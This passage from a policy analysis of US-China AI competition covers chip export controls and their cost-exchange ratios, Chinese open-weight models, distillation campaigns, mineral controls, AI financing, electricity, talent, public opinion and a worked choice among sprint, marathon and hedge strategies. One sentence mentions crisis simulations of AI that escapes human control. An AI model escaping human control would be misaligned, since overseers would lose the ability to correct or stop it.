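The lost profit is also smaller than the lost sales. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after production costs, so $30 billion in sales yields about $22 billion in gross profit. The company may also be able to use much of the same production capacity to make chips for other customers. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier. If other customers would buy nearly every chip it can make, losing its sales in China costs it fairly little.

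These figures give a very rough cost-exchange ratio, which is China's extra spending divided by American companies' lost profit. The least favorable case for the United States counts only Huawei's chips, at $12,000 each, and uses Huang's figure of $50 billion for lost sales. The middle case doubles the extra chip cost to cover other Chinese companies and adds half of the 2024 fund, spread over five years. The most favorable case uses the $20,000 price, adds the whole fund, and assumes that Nvidia recovered three-quarters of its lost profit by selling to others.

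| Billions of dollars a year | Least favorable to the US | Middle | Most favorable to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's extra spending | 9 | 23 | 52 |
| American companies' lost profit | 37 | 22 | 6 |
| Cost-exchange ratio | about 0.2 | about 1 | about 9 |

The available data give too wide a range to show whether the controls cost China more than they cost American companies. Adjusting for the size of the two economies would raise each ratio by roughly half. Two important figures are missing, namely the sales that American makers of chipmaking machines have lost, which would lower the ratio, and what Huawei pays to produce a chip. Part of the price Huawei's customers pay is profit that stays in China, whereas money spent on Nvidia's chips mostly leaves the country.

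The ratio also omits the computing power that China goes without. At B300 prices, $30 billion would buy more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026. Chinese companies keep that money but lose whatever they would have done with the chips. Estimating the value of that loss would require knowing what products and research they gave up.

Washington's aim was closer to denying China computing power than to making it spend money. Chan says the controls are meant to keep American technology out of the Chinese military and preserve the American lead in frontier models. In an April 2026 investigation, the House Select Committee on China complained that the United States had not made full use of China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment. Anyone who values that dependence should see heavy Chinese spending on substitutes as a drawback. The extra spending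 is therefore mostly a side effect, and some supporters of the controls would prefer less of it.

### Waste or a lasting industry?

Huang had long argued that the controls would encourage Chinese competitors and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reported. Events in 2026 partly tested this claim. In January the American government began reviewing individual applications to sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. If companies had bought Chinese chips only as a stopgap, they should have gone back to Nvidia.

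Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

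An H200 has about the same processing power as Nvidia's older H100, the unit in which Epoch AI measures output. The chips in Hong Kong therefore represented about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2026. Beijing was giving up a great deal of computing power to protect its own chipmakers. Some of Nvidia's lost sales now result from that choice, so they are not a cost of American controls.

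The episode also suggests that the Chinese industry will outlast the controls, although partly because the government shields it from competition. TrendForce reports that officials keep pressing chipmakers to expand advanced production. SMIC had record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025, and its competitor Hua Hong was running slightly above planned capacity, according to DW. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

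But China's chip industry could last and still be wasteful. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and some of that depends on Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC's yields should improve with practice, but Nvidia's chips are improving too, and Epoch AI expects the gap in performance per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. The CSIS study called the Chinese effort a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge. China will probably end up with a permanent chip industry that makes computing expensive for its AI companies until at least 2030.

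### Free models and American prices

The most detailed evidence of Chinese pressure on American companies comes from a 20 November report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). Their staff collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

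These numbers are a poor measure of how much money American developers have lost. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. The total was therefore at least $125,000, and probably much more. Without the Chinese models, DoorDash might have paid OpenAI or Anthropic, or it might have used a weaker American open-weight model for free.

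The effect of Chinese models on American prices is equally hard to isolate. Luong found that most Chinese laboratories charge far less than foreign competitors for their high-end products. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability was already falling about 13-fold a year, and American companies also undercut one another. A Chinese release therefore did not necessarily cause an American price cut that followed it. There is no figure for what American companies would have charged if the Chinese models had not existed.

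Even with that figure, the cost-exchange ratio would depend on why a company built its model. Suppose a Chinese company spends $300 million developing a model and $3 million preparing it for release, and American developers lose $150 million in profit as a result. If the company would have built the model anyway for customers at home, the release cost it only $3 million, and the ratio is 50. If it built the model to take business from Americans, the full $303 million counts, and the ratio is about 0.5.

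The chairmen consider the strategy deliberate. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with ties that customers would find hard to break. They also report that leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley (2026) that Beijing was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

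This is good evidence that Beijing wants foreign customers to depend on Chinese AI, but weaker evidence that it wants to drain American companies of money. A government seeking dependence would offer low prices now and tighten the terms later, and the chairmen report signs of this. Newer licenses require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A government trying mainly to hold down American prices would keep the models free and available.

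The companies also have commercial reasons to give models away, even without instruction from the state. A laboratory that is behind the leaders and short of chips cannot easily serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centers, but it can let them run the model on their own hardware. Most likely, the companies act for commercial reasons, Beijing supports them for strategic ones, and both welcome the pressure on American prices as a side effect.

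American users also gain from Chinese open models. Airbnb uses a customized version of Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Whatever Airbnb saves on licenses should be weighed against the sales that American AI companies lose.

The chairmen compare the situation to Chinese telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison looks exaggerated, because DoorDash estimated that it could switch away from most of its models almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system could take six months to replace. The chairmen's warning that models are hard to trace is better supported. Anysphere built its main Cursor model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public found out only because an independent developer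 recognized it.

Washington's response could cost more than the lost sales. The chairmen recommend a national program to build American open-weight models, an inventory of the models inside software products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. Some of these measures may make sense for security reasons. But the United States would bear their costs because it chose to protect itself, like the buyer of Schelling's bulletproof vest, and any future estimate of what Chinese models cost the country should include the price of the program.

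### Training on American models

Distillation mainly lowers China's costs. A 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies concluded that it makes building a frontier model much faster and cheaper, but they did not estimate the savings or the American losses.

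The direct expense of distillation is probably small. At an assumed price of 10 cents each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to three of the companies would have cost $1.6 million. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation. If fees are this low, most of that cost is the research American companies did to make the answers good, which DeepSeek did not pay for.

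American companies spend money on monitoring accounts, sharing information and blocking suspicious customers. They may also invest less in research if competitors can copy the results cheaply. On intent, the agencies say only that the campaigns probably took place "with Chinese government awareness". That does not show that the government ordered them, and a company has an obvious reason to copy a better competitor whether or not its government approves.

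In this case, American politicians speak openly of cost imposition. One group of the chairmen's recommendations is titled "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Higher fees alone would achieve little, because a tenfold increase in the assumed price would bring the cost of 16 million exchanges to only $16 million. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected accounts. That could do more damage, since a company that trained on bad data might have to repeat expensive work, but it would also harm honest customers the monitoring system misidentified.

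Forbes estimates that American data-labeling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to the same Chinese laboratories. The House report cites this estimate without confirming it.

### Controls on minerals

China's most clearly deliberate move has been to restrict mineral exports. China dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and several rare earths, which manufacturers use in some chips, lasers, magnets and precision machines. In 2023 Beijing began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In October 2025 it announced much broader rules on rare earths, with special scrutiny of sales for advanced chips. The following month, after President Trump and President Xi reached a trade truce, it suspended the ban and the October rules for about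 a year.

The timing leaves little doubt that Beijing was retaliating. But it appears to have cared more about coercing Washington into relaxing its rules than about making American companies spend money. The suspension supports this reading because Beijing traded it for concessions.

China's export controls on materials such as gallium can do a lot of damage at little expense to China. For example, a factory that uses $1 million worth of gallium a year to make parts worth $500 million would pay $2 million more a year if the price tripled. If it ran out of gallium for a month, it would lose about $42 million in output, while the Chinese supplier would lose about $83,000 in sales. This gap would narrow once buyers built up stocks or found other suppliers. Repeated restrictions also encourage the rival to develop an industry that no longer needs the exporter, as American chip controls do.

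A real estimate would require figures for the output American manufacturers lost to shortages, what they have since spent on stockpiles and new suppliers, and the sales Chinese exporters gave up. The share that affects AI would be even harder to find, because the same materials go into cars, weapons and phones.

### Where the Soviet comparison fails

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, so American companies did not lose Soviet customers when taxpayers paid for a bomber. Chip controls cost the Treasury very little, but companies such as Nvidia bear most of the loss, so the policy looks cheaper to officials than it is. Companies can push back, however, and the January decision on Nvidia's H200 chip followed months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

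Marshall's reasoning also assumed a roughly fixed Soviet military budget. China's 2024 chip fund drew money from the central government, state banks and state companies, and there is no sign that it took any from the armed forces.

Chinese chip spending also produces civilian goods. SMIC uses its most advanced process to make chips for a phone, and its factories earn revenue and train engineers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which published Luong's paper, describes a similar benefit from open models, which make it cheap to use AI in factories, warehouses and robots and so generate data that can improve the next models. Soviet air-defense batteries had few civilian uses. If half of China's extra spending on chips eventually yielded goods worth what they cost, the middle estimate of the ratio for the chip controls would fall from about 1 to about 0.5.

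Schlesinger wanted Moscow to spend on air defenses because they threatened the United States less than other military spending would. The chip controls have instead encouraged China to invest in its chip industry, which its most capable AI, including military AI, will depend on. Washington may reasonably accept that in exchange for delaying Chinese AI, but by Marshall's standard it has steered Chinese spending in the wrong direction.

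## Endurance: money, electricity and public consent

A country with a sound strategy can still fall behind in a long rivalry if it runs short of money, electricity, skilled people or public support. Marshall was thinking of the defense budget when he warned that rising costs could price the United States out of the competition. Private companies pay for most AI development, so investors could end the effort without any decision by the US or Chinese government.

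### Money

American companies are investing about five times as much in AI as Chinese ones. Caixin Global (2026) reported in September that the rating agency Moody's expected six large American cloud companies to invest more than $785 billion in 2026, and China's leading technology companies to invest $140 billion to $165 billion a year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published the same month, estimated Chinese AI investment in 2026 at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), double the 2025 level and 15 to 20 percent of American investment.

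American spending is also larger relative to the economy. 财新网's November column *AI融资热潮的兴起、裂痕与前景* (2026) gives a higher total for the American cloud companies, $870 billion, or 2.7 percent of national output, and forecasts 4.1 percent in 2027. Rhodium's figure for China is about two-thirds of 1 percent of the country's 2025 output of roughly 140 trillion yuan. China therefore has more room to increase its spending, and the United States has more to lose if the investment fails.

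American cloud companies used to pay for data centers out of their profits, but they increasingly borrow. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each invested more than their operations brought in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The Chinese investment bank CICC expects large cloud companies to need about $3.5 trillion in outside financing over five years, mostly from bonds and private investors. It calculates that AI applications must eventually earn about $1 trillion a year to repay lenders and reward shareholders, which would require revenue to nearly double every year until 2030 (华尔街见闻, *中金：AI的金融时刻*).

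Whether that is enough depends on profit margins and how long the equipment lasts. Suppose $100 of equipment brings in $50 a year. If half of that remains after running costs, the owner recovers the $100 in four years. If only a fifth remains, it takes ten years, and the chips will probably be obsolete by then. CICC similarly finds that with a margin of about 50 percent, the equipment must last around five years to pay for itself, and that with a margin below 20 percent, even long-lived equipment is unlikely to do so.

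Anthropic has made commitments far larger than its current sales. In a November 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, the company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

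If the $895 billion came due evenly over ten years, a simplifying assumption, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, while its revenue is running at $68 billion a year. Another quarter of growth at the latest rate, 47 percent, would lift revenue above the yearly payment, though the company has other costs too. But growth has slowed from 144 percent the quarter before, and lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which gives it time to adjust. If growth stopped for long, the company would have to renegotiate its contracts, borrow more or resell computing power it had promised to buy.

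Chinese companies earn much less from their models than American companies do. 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), which summarizes the Rhodium report, puts the combined revenue of all Chinese models at $10.7 billion a year, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day. The two countries are closer in revenue relative to investment, and neither industry has shown that it can pay for its data centers. Chinese model revenue is about 8 percent of Chinese AI investment, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 13 percent of what the large American companies are investing.

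Several of the largest Chinese investors in AI can draw on other businesses. ByteDance was considering spending as much as $70 billion in 2026 and could cover much of it from its roughly $50 billion profit in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). Alibaba is under more strain. It spent 34 billion yuan ($5 billion) more than it took in during the third quarter and expects its heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Specialist laboratories have fewer other sources of money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models", according to Stan (2026) in *China’s AI financing gap*.

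The Chinese state adds money and direction, but its announced totals are easy to misread. China's planning agency expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, but companies will provide most of it, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The total averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than Rhodium expects for 2026 alone, so it must largely overlap with spending already counted. Digi.no's *Kina investerer tungt i KI* (2026) describes a plan for about 2 trillion yuan of data centers over five years. The state telecommunications companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run them, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology.

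Some of this money is going to waste. On 25 November the Study Times, a Communist Party newspaper, criticized local governments for building computing centers without finding out what customers needed. Many of the centers have chips too weak for large language models, so China has spare computing capacity but a shortage of the kind those models need. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that 71.4 percent of the country's server racks were occupied in June, though that figure does not measure how heavily the chips in them were used.

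For Chinese companies, chips are a tighter limit than money. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and for large data centers that offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Tencent had just increased its quarterly investment more than sixfold, to 81 billion yuan, but its president, Martin Lau, said its next model would take longer to train, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Tencent expected Chinese chips to be enough to run finished models.

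### If the revenue does not come

Investors are already nervous about AI spending. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of these worries. CICC expects disappointing revenue to cause lower share prices, spending cuts and some bad loans before it endangers the financial system. The American bank JPMorganChase is similarly calm. In *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), it expects technology companies' share of bond issuance to rise from 4 percent to a "manageable" 10 percent by 2030. Both banks earn fees from such financing, so their reassurance warrants some caution.

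If American cloud companies halved their 2026 investment, spending would fall by about 1.3 percent of US output. Foreign chipmakers would bear some of that loss, but the rest would be enough to turn a weak year into a recession. Halving investment in China would reduce spending by a third of 1 percent of Chinese output.

*The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) argues that China's way of financing AI may hold up better in a downturn. That is plausible, because state banks can keep lending to projects that private lenders would abandon. But they can also keep funding useless projects, such as half-empty computing centers with weak chips, which add little to national power.

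A crash would not erase the American lead quickly. Suppose the United States has seven times as much AI computing power as China, and chips lose 35 percent of their value a year. If American companies bought no new chips and Chinese companies only replaced theirs, the lead would take about four and a half years to disappear. A two-year slump would do harm, especially to laboratories that depend on new investment, but it would probably not decide the rivalry, whereas a slump of five years or more could.

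### Electricity

Electricity is China's clearest long-term advantage. The generation and price figures below come from JPMorganChase, and the data-center capacities come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The last row assumes data centers use 60 percent of their capacity on average.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 (terawatt-hours) | 4,670 | 10,707 |
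| Increase since 2019 (terawatt-hours) | 221 | more than 2,500 |
| Average price per kilowatt-hour, late 2025 | $0.18 | $0.08 |
| Data-center capacity, end of 2026 (gigawatts) | 56 | more than 24 |
| Data centers' share of generation | about 6% | about 1% |

At these rates, China would in less than four months add enough electricity to double its data centers, while the United States would need about eight years. This comparison exaggerates the American problem, because American generation grew slowly largely for lack of demand, and companies can build power plants once they have customers. But plants and power lines take years to build, and those customers want the electricity now.

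The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that the world's data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI facilities would account for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency also found that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting growth, Asianet Newsable reported. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeded what the local grids could support, and some will never be built. The projected worldwide increase equals only about 15 months of China's recent growth in electricity generation.

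Waiting for electricity costs AI companies more than paying high prices for it. Suppose an advanced chip costs $40,000, lasts five years and draws two kilowatts, including its cooling. Running it in the United States costs about $1,750 a year more than in China because electricity is more expensive. If the chip sits in a warehouse for a year because the data center has no grid connection, the owner loses a fifth of its working life, worth $8,000. The chip may lose value even faster if better chips arrive. Companies therefore have good reason to pay for expensive temporary power.

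Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, which offsets some of the advantage of China's cheaper power. At these prices, the advantage disappears if a Chinese system needs more than about 2.25 times as much electricity as an American one. Abundant power still lets Chinese companies make up for weak chips by using more of them, provided the factories can produce enough. For the next few years, China will probably be short of chips and the United States short of electricity. China's shortage is harder to fix because it requires advanced factories and machines that other countries refuse to sell it, whereas the United States mainly has to build things it already knows how to build.

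### People

Researchers are harder to count than chips, and a few of them may matter more than thousands of others. American AI research depends heavily on people born abroad, many of them in China. The Carnegie Endowment found in late 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still in the United States. That retention rate is high, but it doesn't cover younger researchers who might now decide not to come.

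American immigration policy has made that decision harder. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. A rich laboratory can pay this for a star researcher, but a small company or a university often cannot. The following month, China opened a new visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. Webster argues that a country in a marathon should train more scientists at home and build lasting links with partners, perhaps above all India, while a country in a sprint should give elite researchers visas immediately. A country could do both, but charging a fee to hire foreign specialists does not help with either.

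China educates more of its own researchers but has to keep them. The founders of Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore and sold the business to the American company Meta. Beijing then forbade them to leave China and ordered the companies to undo the sale. JPMorganChase sees this reaction as a sign of how strongly American money attracts Chinese founders. Exit bans may keep successful people in China, but they also give ambitious students a reason to leave before they start a company.

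American laboratories could face a different problem in keeping their staff. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's stock-market listing would make its average employee worth more than $40 million. Few of these people will need the salary, though some will stay because they care about the work. Automation may reduce the damage from departures. If AI takes over more of the research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, a country will depend less on how many researchers it has and more on its computing power. That would favor the United States as long as its lead in chips lasts.

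### Public consent

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. A September poll by Quinnipiac University found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that in each one, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

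Such polls do not show how much people would give up to slow AI down, or whether the issue would affect their vote. Opposition to data centers is of more immediate use to opponents of AI, because local officials approve buildings and state regulators influence electricity bills. A Gallup survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Companies can often move a rejected project to another county, so local opposition mostly causes delay. It could have a larger effect if it spread to the states with the best sites, or if Congress took up the issue.

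Opponents have also gone to court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit most relevant to endurance was filed on 12 November by Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups, which asked a court in San Francisco to block five American companies from further developing their most advanced models, the Claims Journal reported. A court is unlikely to order anything so sweeping, but the groups cited warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity, and some of those leaders have since called for a slower pace.

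The evidence on Chinese opinion is much weaker. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Many Chinese people may really be optimistic, because they have seen new technology raise living standards in their lifetimes. But Beijing discourages open debate about the harm AI might do, so people hear less criticism and may hesitate to express their own.

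The Chinese government's behavior suggests that it is worried about jobs. Two rulings in China have held that companies may not lay off workers because of AI. Youth unemployment there was officially 16.9 percent in March 2026, compared with 8.5 percent in the United States, although China leaves students out of its figure and the United States does not. Neither figure measures job losses from AI, and Chinese youth unemployment was already high before the AI boom. If it rose further, the Communist Party could order companies to keep staff they no longer needed, which would reduce the productivity gains that the AI Plus plan is meant to bring.

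Public discontent would probably slow AI development differently in the United States and China. Americans can block a power line, win a lawsuit or vote for a stricter candidate, and each of these slows development a little. Chinese citizens have fewer ways to object, so AI companies there face less day-to-day opposition. But JPMorganChase notes that a centralized system carries a greater risk of abrupt changes in policy. If the Communist Party feared unrest, it could restrict a whole industry within weeks.

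### Whose side is time on?

Hal Brands, a historian, and Michael Beckley, a political scientist, argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that a long rivalry can be most dangerous near its beginning. Years of fast growth give a rising power great ambitions and a strong military. When its economy then slows and its neighbors unite against it, its leaders conclude that they will never again have so good a chance, and they may take risks they would have avoided while they expected the future to be better.

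Brands and Beckley cite Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, and Japan in 1941, which was running out of oil under an American embargo. They think China is approaching a similar point because of its aging population, slowing economy and increasingly hostile neighbors. They worry most about a war over Taiwan and expect the danger to be greatest in the 2020s. They think the United States has to get through that decade before it can benefit from its long-term strengths.

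A simple calculation shows when such a gamble makes sense. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to a government and defeat is worth 0, that war does 30 in damage whatever the outcome, and that the government has a 40 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 10 on average. If the government expects a peaceful future worth 20, it should wait, even if its chance of winning will be lower in ten years. If it expects a peaceful future worth only 5, it should fight. Decline makes war attractive only if peace looks bad enough, which depends partly on what the rival offers.

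The Soviet Union is an obvious counterexample. Its leaders knew by the 1980s that they were losing ground, and they chose to negotiate. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, in *Graceful Decline?* (2011), studied 18 great powers in relative decline since 1870 and found that most of them reduced their commitments. Brands and Beckley can answer that their theory concerns powers that have recently stopped growing quickly, whereas the Soviet economy had been slowing for decades. This difference is real, but it leaves the theory with fewer supporting cases.

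Chinese leaders also probably do not think their country is declining. Xi Jinping said in 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side. He had reason to say so even if he did not believe it, but China's growth in electricity, robots and chipmaking gives the claim some support. China had not attacked Taiwan by December 2026. That counts slightly against the theory, although the decade that worried Brands and Beckley has several years left.

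AI fits their argument only if Chinese leaders hold certain beliefs. A leader who thinks the rivalry has no finish line can reasonably expect a chip shortage to ease in the 2030s, which makes waiting attractive. But if the same leader believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate permanently, China's chance to win seems to be shrinking, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in performance per chip to widen in 2027. Webster writes that in a real sprint Washington should expect Beijing to act aggressively, even violently. American officials who describe AI as a race for permanent dominance make Beijing more likely to believe that it is one, whether or not that is true.

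Chip controls may also have removed a reason for restraint over Taiwan. Taiwan's factories make most of Nvidia's AI chips, so a war that destroyed them would hurt any country that relied on those chips. The more China has to use its own chips, the less computing power it would lose relative to the United States. China would still have strong reasons to avoid a war, including the risk of nuclear escalation and the damage to its trade.

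A gamble over AI would more likely be smaller than a war. China could steal a model's parameters, sabotage a data center, cut off mineral exports again, or give one laboratory most of the country's advanced chips and order it to work faster. These moves cost far less than an invasion, so a government might try them even if it were only moderately worried about the future. Some would also be hard to trace, so the threat of retaliation would do less to deter them.

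The United States could also be the country that gambles. It leads in chips and investment today, but its companies depend on nervous investors, its grid is slow to expand and its public wants AI to slow down. An American president who expected those problems to get worse might use the lead while it lasted, for example by rushing a dangerous model into military use or threatening China. Both governments could believe that they are losing ground to the other, even though they cannot both be right in every respect, and each would then have a reason to act early.

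## Choosing a strategy without knowing which race it is

A government has to approve power lines, set budgets and recruit researchers years before it can know whether some AI capability will decide the rivalry. The evidence so far is mixed, since AI has advanced quickly but Chinese companies have kept catching up. Officials in Washington therefore need policies that work reasonably well in either kind of race, or that they can change quickly as they learn more.

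### What the two views recommend

The table summarizes what Webster thinks the United States should do if the sprinters are right and if the marathoners are.

| | In a sprint | In a marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Main use of computing power | Training stronger models | Running finished models efficiently |
| Adoption | Less urgent than reaching AGI | The main task, sector by sector |
| Data centers | Huge campuses, as soon as possible | Smaller centers near users |
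| Electricity | Whatever source is fastest to connect | Solar, batteries and gas now; advanced reactors and a bigger grid later |
| Allies | Strict chip embargoes | Long-term partnerships, including with India |
| Other defense programs | Give way to AI | Compete with AI case by case |

Ding, whose paper for RAND is mostly a plan for spreading AI, would give adoption even more weight. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* adds public education, proposing that libraries hold regular demonstrations of AI, much as the Rural Electrification Administration showed rural Americans electric refrigerators in the 1930s. The demonstrations would cost little and might be worthwhile even in a sprint, since public hostility could slow AI in either kind of race.

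The two sets of policies conflict most over decisions that are hard to reverse. A company can later use a training data center to run finished models, even if the site is farther from users than it would like, but a canceled weapon is harder to bring back. Webster thinks a real sprint could mean scaling back or scrapping the Next Generation Air Dominance fighter and the next attack submarine. If AGI then failed to arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and neglected its other defenses.

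Marathoners risk the opposite mistake of waiting for proof of a sprint and starting too late. Webster preferred their approach in 2025 partly because Washington could scale it up later, but power plants and grid connections take years to build. He suggested that marathoners could prepare by laying the groundwork for a huge AGI campus. This advice matters more now because AGI by 2030 looks more likely.

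Neither of Webster's two lists includes work on AI safety. Kahl and Mitre treat safety as a separate contest, a "race to the bottom" in which both countries are tempted to cut corners. They want Washington to run crisis simulations of catastrophic misuse and of AI that escapes human control. In a sprint, every week of testing seems to shrink the lead. A marathon leaves more time for testing, but competing companies may not use it.

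### Policies that suit both

Some policies would help in either race. Webster recommends closer cooperation between AI companies and the security services, continued access to skilled workers from home and abroad, support for leading universities, and an energy policy that uses every available source. He also warns against tariffs on AI goods from trusted partners, because they raise American companies' costs and may divert advanced technology to China.

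Better security at AI laboratories would also help in either kind of race. If a threshold is near, a theft could give the rival the decisive model, and in a long contest theft reduces the return on research spending. Security slows progress because researchers can't share their work freely, but a government would want to accept some of that delay in either case.

Close monitoring is also useful in both races. Kahl and Mitre want the government to follow developments in both Silicon Valley and China and to evaluate frontier models for dangerous uses. The government needs this information in a sprint to know when the threshold is close, and in a marathon to decide which models are worth adopting. Agencies that can test and adopt a new model within weeks would also be valuable in either race.

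Even with these shared policies, the United States still has to choose. It cannot use the same chip to train a frontier model and run a hospital's records system on the same day. It also has to decide how much to spend on each policy, which depends on how likely a threshold is.

### A worked decision

Suppose a government can choose a sprint, a marathon or a hedge. A government that hedges spends most of the money on adoption and lasting strengths, but also pays for secure laboratories, spare electricity and prepared building sites so that the country can speed up if necessary. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

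| | A threshold is near | There is no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 30 |
| Marathon | 20 | 80 |
| Hedge | 70 | 65 |

If p is the probability that a threshold is near, the average payoffs are:

- Sprint: 30 + 70p
- Marathon: 80 − 60p
- Hedge: 65 + 5p

The hedge is best when p is between about 23 and 54 percent, the marathon is best below that range, and the sprint is best above it. At 40 percent, the hedge is worth 67, the sprint 58 and the marathon 56. Two officials who put the probability at 25 and 50 percent could therefore disagree about AGI and still both choose the hedge.

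Accidents widen the range of p over which the hedge is better. If haste causes accidents that lower the sprint's payoffs by 20 points in both cases, to 80 and 10, the hedge remains better until p reaches about 85 percent. An official could then be fairly confident that a threshold was near and still have good reason not to sprint.

The table also shows the value of finding out which race it is. With p at 40 percent, a government that knew the answer would sprint in the first case and run a marathon in the second, for an average of 88. That is 21 more than the average for the hedge, and a larger gain than the government could get by choosing among the three strategies at that probability. But it would have to learn the answer early enough to act on it.

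### What the table leaves out

The most important omission is China's reaction, since the sprint's payoff is 100 only if China carries on as before. If an American sprint led Beijing to concentrate its chips in one laboratory or step up its spying, the United States would be less likely to reach the threshold first, or would reach it with a smaller lead. If this cut the payoff to 70, the sprint would be no better than the hedge even if a threshold were certain, and worse in every other case.

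China could also react to the hedge, because prepared sites and stockpiled chips would look like preparations for a sprint, whatever Washington said about them. If the Chinese response lowered the hedge's payoff near a threshold from 70 to 45, and the sprint's payoff stayed at 70, the hedge would be best only between about 38 and 58 percent. A hedge therefore works better if the rival can see its limits, for example because most of the spare computing power visibly runs hospitals and factories.

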